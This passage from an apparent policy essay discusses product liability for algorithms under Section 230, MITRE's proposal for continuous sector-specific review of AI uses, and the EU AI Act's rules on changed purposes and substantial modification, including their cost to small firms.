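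The *Patterson* majority held that Section 230 protected the platforms even though the claimants called the algorithms defective products. The two dissenting judges would have let the claims continue. Courts therefore still disagree about when a recommendation is the platform's own conduct rather than part of publishing other people's posts.

These cases support the view that a product can create liability without malfunctioning. They are weaker evidence about context shift. The young woman in *K.G.M.* argued that the platforms' features were dangerous to children while she was using them, not that they had been safe until society changed. Her claim is closer to describing a flaw present at release, by the test used for the housing office.

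### Continuous review and the cost of uncertainty

Lawsuits usually come after the injury, so some writers want regulators to look for changes earlier. MITRE proposed in 2023 that each industry's regulators continuously analyse individual uses of AI, because the right rules will change as the technology and its uses change. It preferred industry regulators to a single AI agency. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, already knows how hospitals work and could extend its medical software rules to AI.

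Continuous review has a clear advantage over waiting for a substantial modification, because the regulator watches how the system is used. A benefits regulator would probably learn of new identity checks from its ordinary work, and could ask every agency with a fraud screen to recalculate how many flagged people are honest. But the regulator would need staff and data for each use case. MITRE says that existing regulators will have to build up their AI expertise and may need AI to help with the analysis. It reports no trial of continuous review, so the effect on harm is unknown.

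The main objection is that a company cannot easily comply with a duty that has no clear limits. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who calls the AI Act's rule on changed purposes a potential "massive time bomb". He worries that companies may become high-risk providers without realising it, for example when an employee uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs even though Microsoft has forbidden that use. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers.

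Uncertainty costs small firms proportionally more. A yearly legal and technical review costing €100,000 would take 10 per cent of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million, but 0.01 per cent at one with sales of €1 billion. A large firm can also lobby for rules that suit its existing procedures. The Omnibus acknowledges that complying with the Act proved more burdensome than expected, and it extends several concessions to smaller companies. MITRE warned that some proposals for regulating AI could limit competition.

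The objection is a better reason to make duties specific than to drop them. If nobody reviews the fraud screen, any harm from a social change falls on the claimants, who are less able to bear it than either firm. A small supplier also doesn't have to monitor all of society. Regulators could publish a short assumption register for each use, so that every firm tracked the same few indicators. Schnurr similarly proposes listing examples of software changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

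Such lists would give companies more certainty, but an authority would still need a power like Article 82 to deal with changes that nobody had listed. The article is less threatening to an honest operator than an open-ended duty backed by fines, because it requires the operator to correct the system but does not itself penalize them for the time when the system complied.
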